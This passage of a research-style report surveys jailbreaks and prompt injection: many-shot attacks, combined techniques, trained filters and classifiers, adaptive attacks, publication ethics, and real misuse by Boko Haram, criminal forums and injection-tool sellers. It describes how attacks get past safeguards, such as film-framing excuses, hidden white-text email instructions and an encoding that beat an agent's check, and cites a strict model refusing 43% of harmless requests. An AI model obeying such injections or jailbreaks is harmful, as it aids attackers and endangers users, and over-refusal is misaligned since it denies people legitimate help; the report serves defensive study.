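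Angell and colleagues then trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless requests. After this training, jailbreaks made for the imitator worked better on the original. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text. If so, adding examples to safety training may leave that flaw in place. An attacker could also practise on an imitation without sending the target a harmful request. The targets were open-weight models, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work against a hosted product with filters.

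### Training against many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations, is a good test of how much extra training can do. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how the likelihood of a harmful answer changed with the number of invented conversations, n. On average, −log(probability of a harmful answer) = Cn^(−α) + K, where C sets how high the curve starts, α how quickly it falls, and K the level at which it flattens out. A lower value on the left side means a harmful answer is more likely.

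Ordinary safety training raised the starting point, C, but did not reduce α. If α is 0.5 and K is zero, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many invented conversations to get the same result, such as 512 instead of 128. That is an obstacle if the model accepts only short inputs. But during 2023 the longest inputs that models accepted grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million, which left room for many more examples. The researchers also trained models to respond harmlessly to the attack itself, but long enough prompts still got through.

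The attack is hard to remove because it uses an ability that customers want. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes it as a special case of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. A customer might paste in 50 product descriptions and ask for another in the same style. The models' performance on harmless tasks improved with more examples, following the same kind of power law as the attack did. Weakening this ability could make a model less useful, and so would accepting only short inputs. Anil and colleagues also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so a more capable model may need more protection.

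When the researchers translated the conversations or swapped the labels for user and assistant, the curve's starting point moved but its slope hardly changed, so these changes didn't help the defence either. A filter that looked for the usual labels would have missed these versions.

Later work is more encouraging. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) combined extra training with cleaning up the input. Each measure helped a little, and together they significantly weakened the attack, while the model could still learn from harmless examples. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that needs no retraining. Harmful examples gradually move the model's internal representation of a request away from the region associated with refusal, so the defence adds one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end to move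 it back.

Even in 2024, changes outside the model had worked better than training. Rylan Schaeffer, who co-wrote the original paper, reports that modifying the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. The 2024 findings are therefore strong evidence that training alone didn't remove this technique, but they do little to show that developers can't block it by other means.

### Combining techniques

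A developer may block two techniques separately and still leave a model vulnerable to an attacker who combines them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this to mismatched generalisation. Safety training may include examples of role play and examples of ciphers, but a role play that contains a cipher can fall outside both sets. The study reports that its tests of such compound attacks support this explanation.

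There are also too many possible combinations for a list of banned texts to cover. With FAR.AI's building blocks, an attacker can pick one of 23 core strategies, switch each of 21 additions on or off, and use at most one of 17 disguises and at most one of six follow-ups. That gives 23 × 2^21 × 18 × 7, or about 6 billion combinations. Many of these break the team's rules for a valid attack, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million that don't. A developer who blocked a million exact texts would cover less than 1% of those.

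Most variants don't work. But if the 18 universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found among 1,000 random variants on Gemini 3.1 Pro are typical, the full set contains more than a million working jailbreaks. FAR.AI found none in 1,000 on Fable 5, but that would be unsurprising even if 0.1% of the variants, or about 100,000, worked. These estimates are rough because the team spread its sample evenly across the core strategies, but they show why removing known examples one by one makes so little difference.

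Adding techniques doesn't always strengthen an attack. FAR.AI used at most one disguise at a time because models often can't understand text disguised in several ways. Some of its additions had no effect or made an attack less successful. Anil and colleagues got mixed results when they added adversarial suffixes to many-shot prompts, but asking the model to open with agreement helped at every prompt length. An experienced attacker can skip the poor combinations, which probably explains much of the expert's advantage over random search in FAR.AI's tests.

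### The cost of blocking broadly

A developer could respond by blocking the whole technique. A ban on role play would stop DAN and every other character, but it would also stop novelists, language students and people rehearsing job interviews. A ban on encoded text would annoy programmers, who often use Base64.

When attacks are rare, even a very accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests. A company might accept that many wrongly blocked requests to stop questions about nerve agents, but not to stop every mention of a fictional character. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem when its new classifier for Fable 5 interrupted routine coding more often.

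Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, give figures that show the same trade-off. They gave twelve small models the same safety training and tested them on plainly harmful requests, on jailbreaks and on harmless requests, many of which came from tests of excessive refusal. These are the results for the models that answered the fewest and the most harmless requests:

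| Share of requests answered | Strictest model | Most permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 56.6% | 74.1% |
| Plainly harmful requests | 22.1% | 29.5% |
| Harmful requests inside a jailbreak | 47.5% | 50.6% |

The strictest model refused 43% of the harmless requests, compared with 26% for the most permissive. It answered 7.4 percentage points fewer of the plainly harmful requests than the most permissive model but only 3.1 points fewer of the jailbreaks, so refusing more often did little to protect it against people who disguised what they wanted.

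These rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because many of the harmless requests look suspicious. The automated judge also mistook some refusals for answers, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the percentages. Larger commercial models may manage the trade-off better.

### Identical training, different weaknesses

Those twelve models had learned from the same data and differed only in chance details of their training. Nobody had deliberately made one stricter than another. Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether such details also determine which jailbreaks work.

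Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining starts from random numbers and takes the text in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of text. They then post-trained each one twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models with about a billion parameters each.

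Researchers sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to each model 20 times and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They called a prompt reliable on a model if the model failed to refuse it at least 90% of the time.

| What two models had in common | Correlation between their weaknesses | Same most effective template | Prompts reliable on one that were also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
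| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 27% of pairs | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | Not given | 58.7% |

The match between two models' weaknesses across the prompts was measured as a correlation, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Repeating the pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation considerably, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The 91 jailbreak templates are standard wordings into which a tester can insert different requests. After a new pretraining run, the template that had worked best was usually no longer the most effective.

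Even training with the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training text, didn't reproduce the weaknesses. The researchers repeated one run twice with the original seed, and the three resulting models had an average correlation of only 0.844. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out the calculations had produced different models.

The twelve models were trained on the same data and came from three pretraining runs with four rounds of post-training each. Only 151 of the 3,212 prompts (4.7%) were reliable on all twelve, and 215 (6.7%) got past refusal at most one time in ten on every model. How well the rest worked depended at least partly on which model was tested.

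The 4.7% is probably too high, because correcting the judge's labels based on a sample checked by people lowered the models' average rate of non-refusal from 52.8% to 27.8%. The judge's mistakes don't explain the main finding, though, because the gap between the kinds of pair remained when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers by hand. The size of the models is a more serious doubt, because the largest tested had only a billion parameters. The gap also appeared in smaller models, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a model close to those in commercial products.

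The results help explain how a known technique can survive when particular prompts stop working. On average, the prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from a separate training run on the same data. An attacker with a long list of old prompts would therefore have a good chance of finding some that worked on the new model, though not always the same ones.

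A company that builds on someone else's model should rerun all its attacks after each update, including those that failed last time. If it retests only the attack that used to work best, it could miss another that now works better. This matters most after a new pretraining run, but suppliers don't always say what has changed. Even when the pretraining run was the same, the best template changed in a third of pairs, although some of this was sampling noise. Real updates usually change the training examples as well as their order, so they could alter the ranking more.

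The number of tries matters as well. A prompt with a 10% success rate will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 refusals don't show that it is harmless. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack with a 1% success rate succeed, a tester needs about 300 tries. Running that many for every attack in a catalogue may be too expensive, so it makes sense to repeat most often the attacks that would do the most damage.

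### Old versions, downloaded models and missing filters

A developer can fix a hosted model for all its users, but it can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even if it publishes a safer version, anyone can keep the old one, copy it or retrain it to remove its refusals. A company that hosts its own model can also put filters around it, as Timm and colleagues note, but someone running a private copy controls the software that runs the model and has no reason to add them.

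Attackers can also use downloaded models to help attack hosted ones. Anil and colleagues used a model that had not been trained to avoid harmful answers to write the harmful conversations for their many-shot prompts, and noted that an open-source model would also work. Improving a hosted model's refusals therefore does not prevent attackers from getting help from other models.

Companies may keep using an old version of a hosted model so that an update doesn't disrupt their product, and so miss the new safety training. That may be why one product in Unit 42's tests still leaked text when asked to repeat something endlessly, almost a year after OpenAI began blocking such requests.

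Safety also depends on how people reach the model. In 2024, an attacker couldn't use the basic form of many-shot jailbreaking on the ChatGPT or Claude websites, because neither let users insert an invented conversation history. Developers could insert one through the API. A company that puts its own chat window on the model may restrict this again, but if it leaves out the original product's filters, its customers get the same model with less protection.

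### More places to hide text

A filter that checks only the user's message will miss a prompt injection placed anywhere else. An attacker may have access only to a chatbot's message box, but Timm and colleagues list several other places where attackers can put text, including the system prompt, earlier messages, tool descriptions and tool results. They add that models sometimes treat text from tools as more authoritative than the user's.

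Each new connection can also have its own flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published over about ten days in July. One involved Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that starts some of its built-in tasks when the user clicks. It did not check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Better safety training would not have fixed this, because the flaw was in the extension. Another attack planted false information in an agent's memory, where it might affect later tasks.

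According to a 2026 Menlo report cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have given AI agents access to their email and 27% to their calendars. The article is mainly about Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email containing a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user that it was malicious. But Manus had already begun to follow the instruction before a safety check interrupted it.

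The researchers therefore looked for a disguise that the check wouldn't detect in time. They tried a common encoding and other approaches before finding a rare way of writing program code that worked. While decoding the email, Manus ran the code it contained and warned the user only afterwards. The test code was harmless, but an attacker could have sent harmful code.

Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and this route no longer works. Wei and colleagues had already described disguised requests in 2023, but the unusual encoding made the technique effective again. The agent's ability to run code also made it much more dangerous than in a chatbot that only displays text. Salt Labs concluded that companies need to control what an agent does with its tools as well as inspect its prompts. An agent that couldn't run code from an email would have been safe from this attack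 even if its check had missed the disguise.

The model still has no firm boundary between instructions and data, so whoever adds a source of text has to consider what an injection there could do. This may be someone other than the model's developer. For example, a company can connect a well-tested model to its customer database in an afternoon without anyone testing the two together.

### Fixes that stay with one developer

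A developer that finds a good defence doesn't have to share it, and its competitors don't have to adopt it. Other developers have publicly described defences against the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI recommends screening a model's input, reasoning and output, and monitoring its internal signals, so that one layer can catch what another misses. It also recommends testing combinations of techniques.

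Even with a public description, a developer still has to train the filters on its own data, pay to run them on every request and decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block. A company that considers the risk small may spend the money elsewhere. A company may also not know that it has the problem, because with the weak reporting channels described earlier, a researcher's warning to one developer often doesn't reach the others.

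Someone who wants dangerous help can try the same technique on several models. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs more than a hundred times as much for some leading models as for others. A technique that one developer has blocked therefore remains useful to attackers as long as it works on another capable model.

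## Whether defences trained on known attacks stop new ones

A developer can block a published attack and also use it to train the model itself or a filter around the model. If this training also stopped attacks that nobody has written yet, that would be a strong argument for publishing. In experiments, the training works well against rewordings and close variants of the same technique. It works much less well against attacks designed to beat the finished defence, and training on a larger collection of attacks doesn't always make the defence stronger.

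### One example per technique

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues got some of the most encouraging results. They tested how well a developer could block a new jailbreak after seeing it once, rather than trying to stop every jailbreak in advance. They started with one successful example of each of six techniques, including ciphers and many-shot jailbreaking. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained an input filter on these imitations and on harmless requests.

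Averaged over three models, including GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by 99.6%. Each technique also had a variant that was new to the filter, such as a different cipher, and the success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%. The filter refused hardly any more harmless requests than before.

Another defence in the same experiment, which needed less computation, matched patterns in the text instead of training a filter. It also did well against the original techniques but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the trained filter did, so the filter had apparently learned something more general than the wording. Generating more imitations of each example made the trained filter much better, so a large number of texts does help when the aim is to cover one technique thoroughly.

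These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that a few examples can be enough to block a class of jailbreaks. But nobody attacked the filter after its training, and the researchers had thought of the variants beforehand. The developer also has to notice the first successful jailbreak. A public catalogue can supply that example, but so can a private report, such as the one from Amazon that led Anthropic to train a new classifier.

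### 7,132 attacks against 4,282

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether thousands of examples are more useful than one for defending against indirect prompt injection. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Each tool trains a model to write injections by rewarding the ones that work. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

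The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it when it finished the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies on 40 different tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel and banking jobs, using three attacks not used in training. One attack was static, while the other two kept rewriting each injection for up to about 250 tries. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

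He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour. The last column gives the results for their own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
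| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet training on them gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. But there were only 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and three of the four gaps between these tools amount to one or two tasks. Even the largest gap, 19 tasks against 11, isn't conclusive, because chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in ten if the two copies were equally vulnerable. The safest reading is that two-thirds more attacks brought no visible benefit. The percentages are also a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in general, because the team picked tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

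The researchers think both tools found a few techniques and then kept rewording them. Both tools encourage varied wording rather than varied techniques. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text was enough to count as variety.

To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They condensed these descriptions into a short list of techniques. A second model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained injections from an attack outside the collection. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine stages, so the thousands of injections it collected later apparently added little. Nobody has compared the second model's grades with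 human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that lack of variety was the only cause.

### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE-Red gives its attack-writing model an extra reward when an injection works in a way the list doesn't yet cover. Its scores reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Training on its attacks gave the best result in every row of the table.

PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks on both models, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of number. The Llama results come closest to doing so, because PIPETTE-Red found 2,112 attacks there, only 18% more than PISmith. Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks instead of PISmith's still lowered the success rate from 27.5% to 10% with one training method and from 20% to 5% with the other. The tools also sampled the practice tasks differently, which may explain some of the difference.

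Training on attacks can make an agent less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's collection, Llama finished 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. The full PIPETTE system therefore also changes the training so that the agent learns to check whether the latest tool output contains an instruction, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. With this training, both small models finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

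Static attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. The rewriting attacks succeeded more often. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, the stronger of the two rewriting attacks succeeded on 70% of the 40 tasks with no added defence, 30% with an earlier trained defence called SecOPD, and 5% with PIPETTE. PIPETTE's worst result was on gpt-oss-20b, where the attack success rate was 10%, down from 92.5%.

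These improvements are large, but they were measured against a modest attacker. The model that rewrote the injections had only four billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. He et al. acknowledge that a larger budget might raise the success rates.

### Attacks developed against the defence

Other defences have looked this good until someone tried harder to break them. AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) raised that rate to 96% with an automated search. They tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

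Two more of the 12 relied on training against known attacks, and the adaptive attacks succeeded in every case the researchers tried. Separate filters did little better, with attacks getting past three of the four more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a contest with over 500 entrants, people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, whereas the automated search broke 69%.

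He and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign in 2026. Their stronger rewriting attack hijacked it on 12.5% of tasks, but hijacked the unprotected version of the model on only 17.5%, so the attack was weak against this model even without the defence. An "adaptive" test can be anything from a small model making 250 tries to experts with ample computing power, and a low success rate is evidence that a defence works only if the attack does much better against an unprotected model.

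Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image recognition. Training on a fixed set of altered images failed as soon as attackers adapted. Models became meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated fresh attacks against them throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. PIPETTE also trains on attacks against the model itself, but it collects them only once, before training, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only in the trained version.

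The attackers in these tests had advantages that many criminals lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and the search attacks on filters could use the filters' confidence scores. The researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, which would include most people who copy a prompt from a catalogue.

Google DeepMind found a difference between old and new attacks when it tested Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model on successful injections, each paired with the response the model should have given. The researchers first tested it on 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. They then ran their attack methods again, directly against Gemini 2.5, to try to steal a user's passport number.

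| Test | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old injections | 92% | 18% |
| New plain-language injections, through email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New plain-language injections, through a calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| New injections of random-looking text, through a calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Google DeepMind had used the attack method behind the 94.6% result to help produce its training data, but running it afresh still found an injection that nearly always worked. Shi and colleagues say that if they had stopped after the first test, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

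Training still lowered the average success rate across all the new attacks from 89% to 42%, with no noticeable loss of general ability. Adding a written warning after the untrusted text cut the 94.6% success rate to 6.2%, but the warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would hinder users who wanted it to share some. All these tests were on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products. Shi and colleagues conclude that training on attacks is necessary but not sufficient.

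### Anthropic's classifiers

A developer can also generate training data from a description of the content it wants to block. For the Constitutional Classifiers described earlier, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution" that defined permitted and forbidden content, then used a language model to generate many training examples from it. The classifiers could therefore learn to recognise dangerous subjects as well as the wording of known attacks. The first version added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

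Further testing showed that attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through innocent-looking text. They could also get past the output classifier by having the model answer in disguised terms, because that classifier checked the answer without the request. In January 2026, a team led by Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, which included Sharma, published a successor in which one classifier checks the request and answer together. The existing input classifier could do this, so the team didn't need a new training method. The attacks had been more useful for showing what each classifier missed than as extra training examples.

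Reading both together cost 50% more. The final version saves money by checking all traffic with a cheap probe of the protected model's internal activations and passing only the suspicious portion, about 5.5%, to a separate classifier.

The team paid people to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

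| Version | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Cost compared with the old design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

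The final version refuses about 0.05% of requests, down from 0.38% for the original. Most of that improvement doesn't come from the new design, since the version of the old design in this comparison refused only 0.073%. The reduction in cost is much clearer.

The gain in security is probably real, but the counts are small. At the old design's rate, testers would be expected to find about four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, using substantial effort and automated tools.

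Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%. The team worries that attackers will find methods that do less damage to the answers.

This approach suits jailbreaks about weapons because the forbidden subject is fairly easy to define. It would be harder to use against prompt injection, since injected requests are often ordinary.

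### What a good score on a catalogue shows

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared known prompts with methods that write their own. They tested attacks on nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, with eight defences running together. The defences completely stopped three popular prompts from JailbreakChat and automated methods that start from known prompts, including one that had succeeded 87% of the time without the defences. Four methods that don't start from known prompts still succeeded 16% to 36% of the time.

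The absolute success rates are uncertain because the models answered 42% of the questions with no jailbreak or added defence, and JailMeter found this benchmark's judge far too lenient. The difference between the known prompts and the other methods is more reliable, and one small filter, Meta's Prompt Guard, could produce most of it alone. It cut the success rate of the known prompts to zero but lowered that of one other method only from 65% to 59%. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive injections succeeded more than 90% of the time against a filter from the same family.

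A product that scores well on a catalogue of fixed prompts will therefore probably stop people who copy those prompts, but it may not stop someone who runs an attack tool against the product itself.

The score means even less if the defence was trained on similar material. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of injection filters, includes 405 injections disguised by changes to individual characters. It notes that all three kinds of disguise also appear in the training data, so the test doesn't measure resistance to new ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a stricter method, which is to leave a whole dataset out of training and test on that. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which ordinary tests made filters look several points better than this method did. Even this method uses static attacks, so a developer still needs to have someone attack the finished product.

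A total can also hide a lack of variety. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 texts, of which 900 use one technique and the other 100 are split evenly among ten more. A filter that stops the common technique and five of the others blocks 95% of the texts but only six of the 11 techniques, so an attacker can still use the other five. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) suggests that a buyer whose supplier says it has tested against thousands of successful attacks should ask how many were really the same one.

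For training a defence, a catalogue with one clear example of each of 50 techniques is probably more useful than one with 5,000 versions of the same few. Peng and colleagues' experiment showed that a language model can write a thousand imitations of a technique from one example. But a model can't be relied on to supply techniques the catalogue lacks, since PISmith and RL-Hammer mostly produced more examples of what they had already found.

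## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A list of techniques that helps a developer train a filter can also help someone get past it. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe proposed weighing the two effects by comparing what attackers and defenders would each gain from a publication, given what they would have known without it. Publication favours defenders when attackers could have found the method anyway and defenders can act on the information, but attackers benefit more when few of them would have found it and any fix is slow, partial or hard to distribute.

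### The Goldilocks zone

Publication helps an attacker less if they would have discovered the method anyway or heard about it from other attackers. The attacker also has to be able to use it. People with no relevant skill can't apply a research paper and experts don't need it, so publication most helps the people in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published, since an explanation of an idea mainly helps skilled people, while finished code or a prompt to paste also helps people with almost no skill.

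Defenders also need a fix they can distribute. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, so building owners could do little in the short term.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument that publishing does no harm because another research group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. In 2023, Zou and colleagues defended full publication of their adversarial suffix attack partly by arguing that any determined team would have found it. This is a good reason to publish if that team might be criminals, but not if it would be another university.

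Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They were mainly thinking of AI used to deceive people, such as by faking a voice on the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Their questions also apply to jailbreaks and injections, but their conclusion may not, because these attacks exploit software that a developer can at least partly change.

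### A prompt, a technique and a weapons jailbreak

| What someone publishes | Which attackers gain | What defenders can do | Who probably gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact text of a jailbreak that works on a current product | People who can paste a prompt but couldn't write one | The developer can block the text for every user of a hosted model | Attackers, until the developer blocks it |
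| A well-known general technique, such as role play | Few, because most know it or could think of it | Companies can test for it and limit what their products can do | Defenders |
| A universal jailbreak for requests about weapons | People who could follow the instructions but couldn't get past the safeguards | A few developers can work on a fix, but potential victims can do almost nothing | Attackers |

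A private report would give the developer the exact text of an attack, so publishing the text adds little unless the developer ignores such reports. Once the developer has blocked the text, publishing it does less harm and lets other companies test with it, although a reworded version may still work.

The answer for general techniques is most convincing for old techniques and for prompt injection. Limiting what a product can do helps less against a jailbreak. More attackers will also be learning of a technique for the first time if it is new.

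Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with nuclear engineering is useful for jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, a city can't use a jailbreak to protect itself from a chemical attack. The few developers who could work on a fix do need the details, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that several have no proper channel for receiving them privately. That is a better reason to open such channels than to publish the jailbreak, because the possible harm is so great that even a small advantage to attackers matters.

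The answer also depends on the model. FAR.AI built universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 from mostly public parts for about $58 each. A moderately skilled attacker could probably do the same, so withholding a finished prompt offers limited protection. Withholding one offers more protection for a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has got that model to help with cyberattacks.

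### Boko Haram's training in jailbreaks

The most serious account of real use is a University of Cambridge study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, published on July 10, 2026. Antonia Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said both main factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to improve explosives, troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

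Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State taught selected commanders to prompt and jailbreak AI models. Former members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one with about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. When a chatbot refused, trained users could ask the trainers for help, change accounts or try another company's model.

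One commander said users could get past a refusal by claiming to need the details for something like a film, a version of the fictional framing that appears in most public catalogues. This worked well at the time. Most of the use in the study dates from 2024, and storytelling prompts succeeded more than half the time in Unit 42's tests that November. But the excuse is so simple that the trainers could have thought of it themselves, and neither account traces it to a published list. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers were sharing the knowledge with one another, and removing every public catalogue would not have stopped the lessons.

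Harm probably followed, since former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. However, Juelich did not measure how much AI had contributed or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Some of the help, such as advice on vehicle repair, needed no jailbreak. Even dangerous requests may not always need one. ASIS International cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases.

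The study doesn't show whether the same excuses work on current models, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved greatly since 2024. Boko Haram may also be unusual. It has a reputation for adapting quickly, whereas CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that terrorist groups generally prefer cheap, reliable methods because failure can destroy them. But supporters of other groups exchange this knowledge too. DW cites researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, who saw extremists on Telegram sharing prompts and ways to get the answers they wanted from chatbots.

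### What criminals say about jailbreaks

Criminals' own forums offer a much larger sample. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 forum threads related to AI, from ChatGPT's release to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later added threads up to July 10, 2026.

Forum users had some early success with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 they complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. In Shen and colleagues' 2023 tests, one of the most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from complaints and the other from an experiment, but they suggest that developers now block public jailbreaks much faster.

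Many users then turned to well-established jailbreaks for downloaded open models, where old published texts remain useful. These models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware.

Some sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime. The apparent developers of one eventually admitted that anyone could get the same or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products successfully to learn hacking or write working tools. Experienced criminals saved time with AI, but mostly on ordinary programming, which needs no jailbreak.

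So people on these forums relied heavily on published jailbreaks, but little harm from hacking seems to have followed. Sexual images are an exception. In 2023 one user was already selling fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each, made with an image model that was either jailbroken or poorly protected. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of such services to see whether safeguards are working, since better safeguards should raise them.

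The forums may give too reassuring a picture. Successful criminals have good reason not to describe their methods, and professional gangs don't need a public forum. By 2026 the jailbreaks on the forums had become more elaborate. One had a weaker model begin an answer and a stronger one continue it. This is close to a principle Wei and colleagues published in 2023, that a model tends to carry on from an agreeable opening. Criminals who can't do this themselves can hire someone, and Sophos has seen more advertisements for AI prompt engineers on underground forums since January 2026. The forum data end in July, so they don't cover how people have used the stronger models released since then.

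### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have begun selling software that writes indirect prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes tools that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

The email tool writes the instruction in white text on a white background, a method researchers had publicly predicted criminals would adopt. The calendar tool hides the instruction in what looks like a meeting agenda. Some calendars add an invitation before the user accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read the instruction even if the user hasn't opened anything. Proofpoint considers some of these delivery methods new, though criminals had long used calendar invitations for ordinary phishing.

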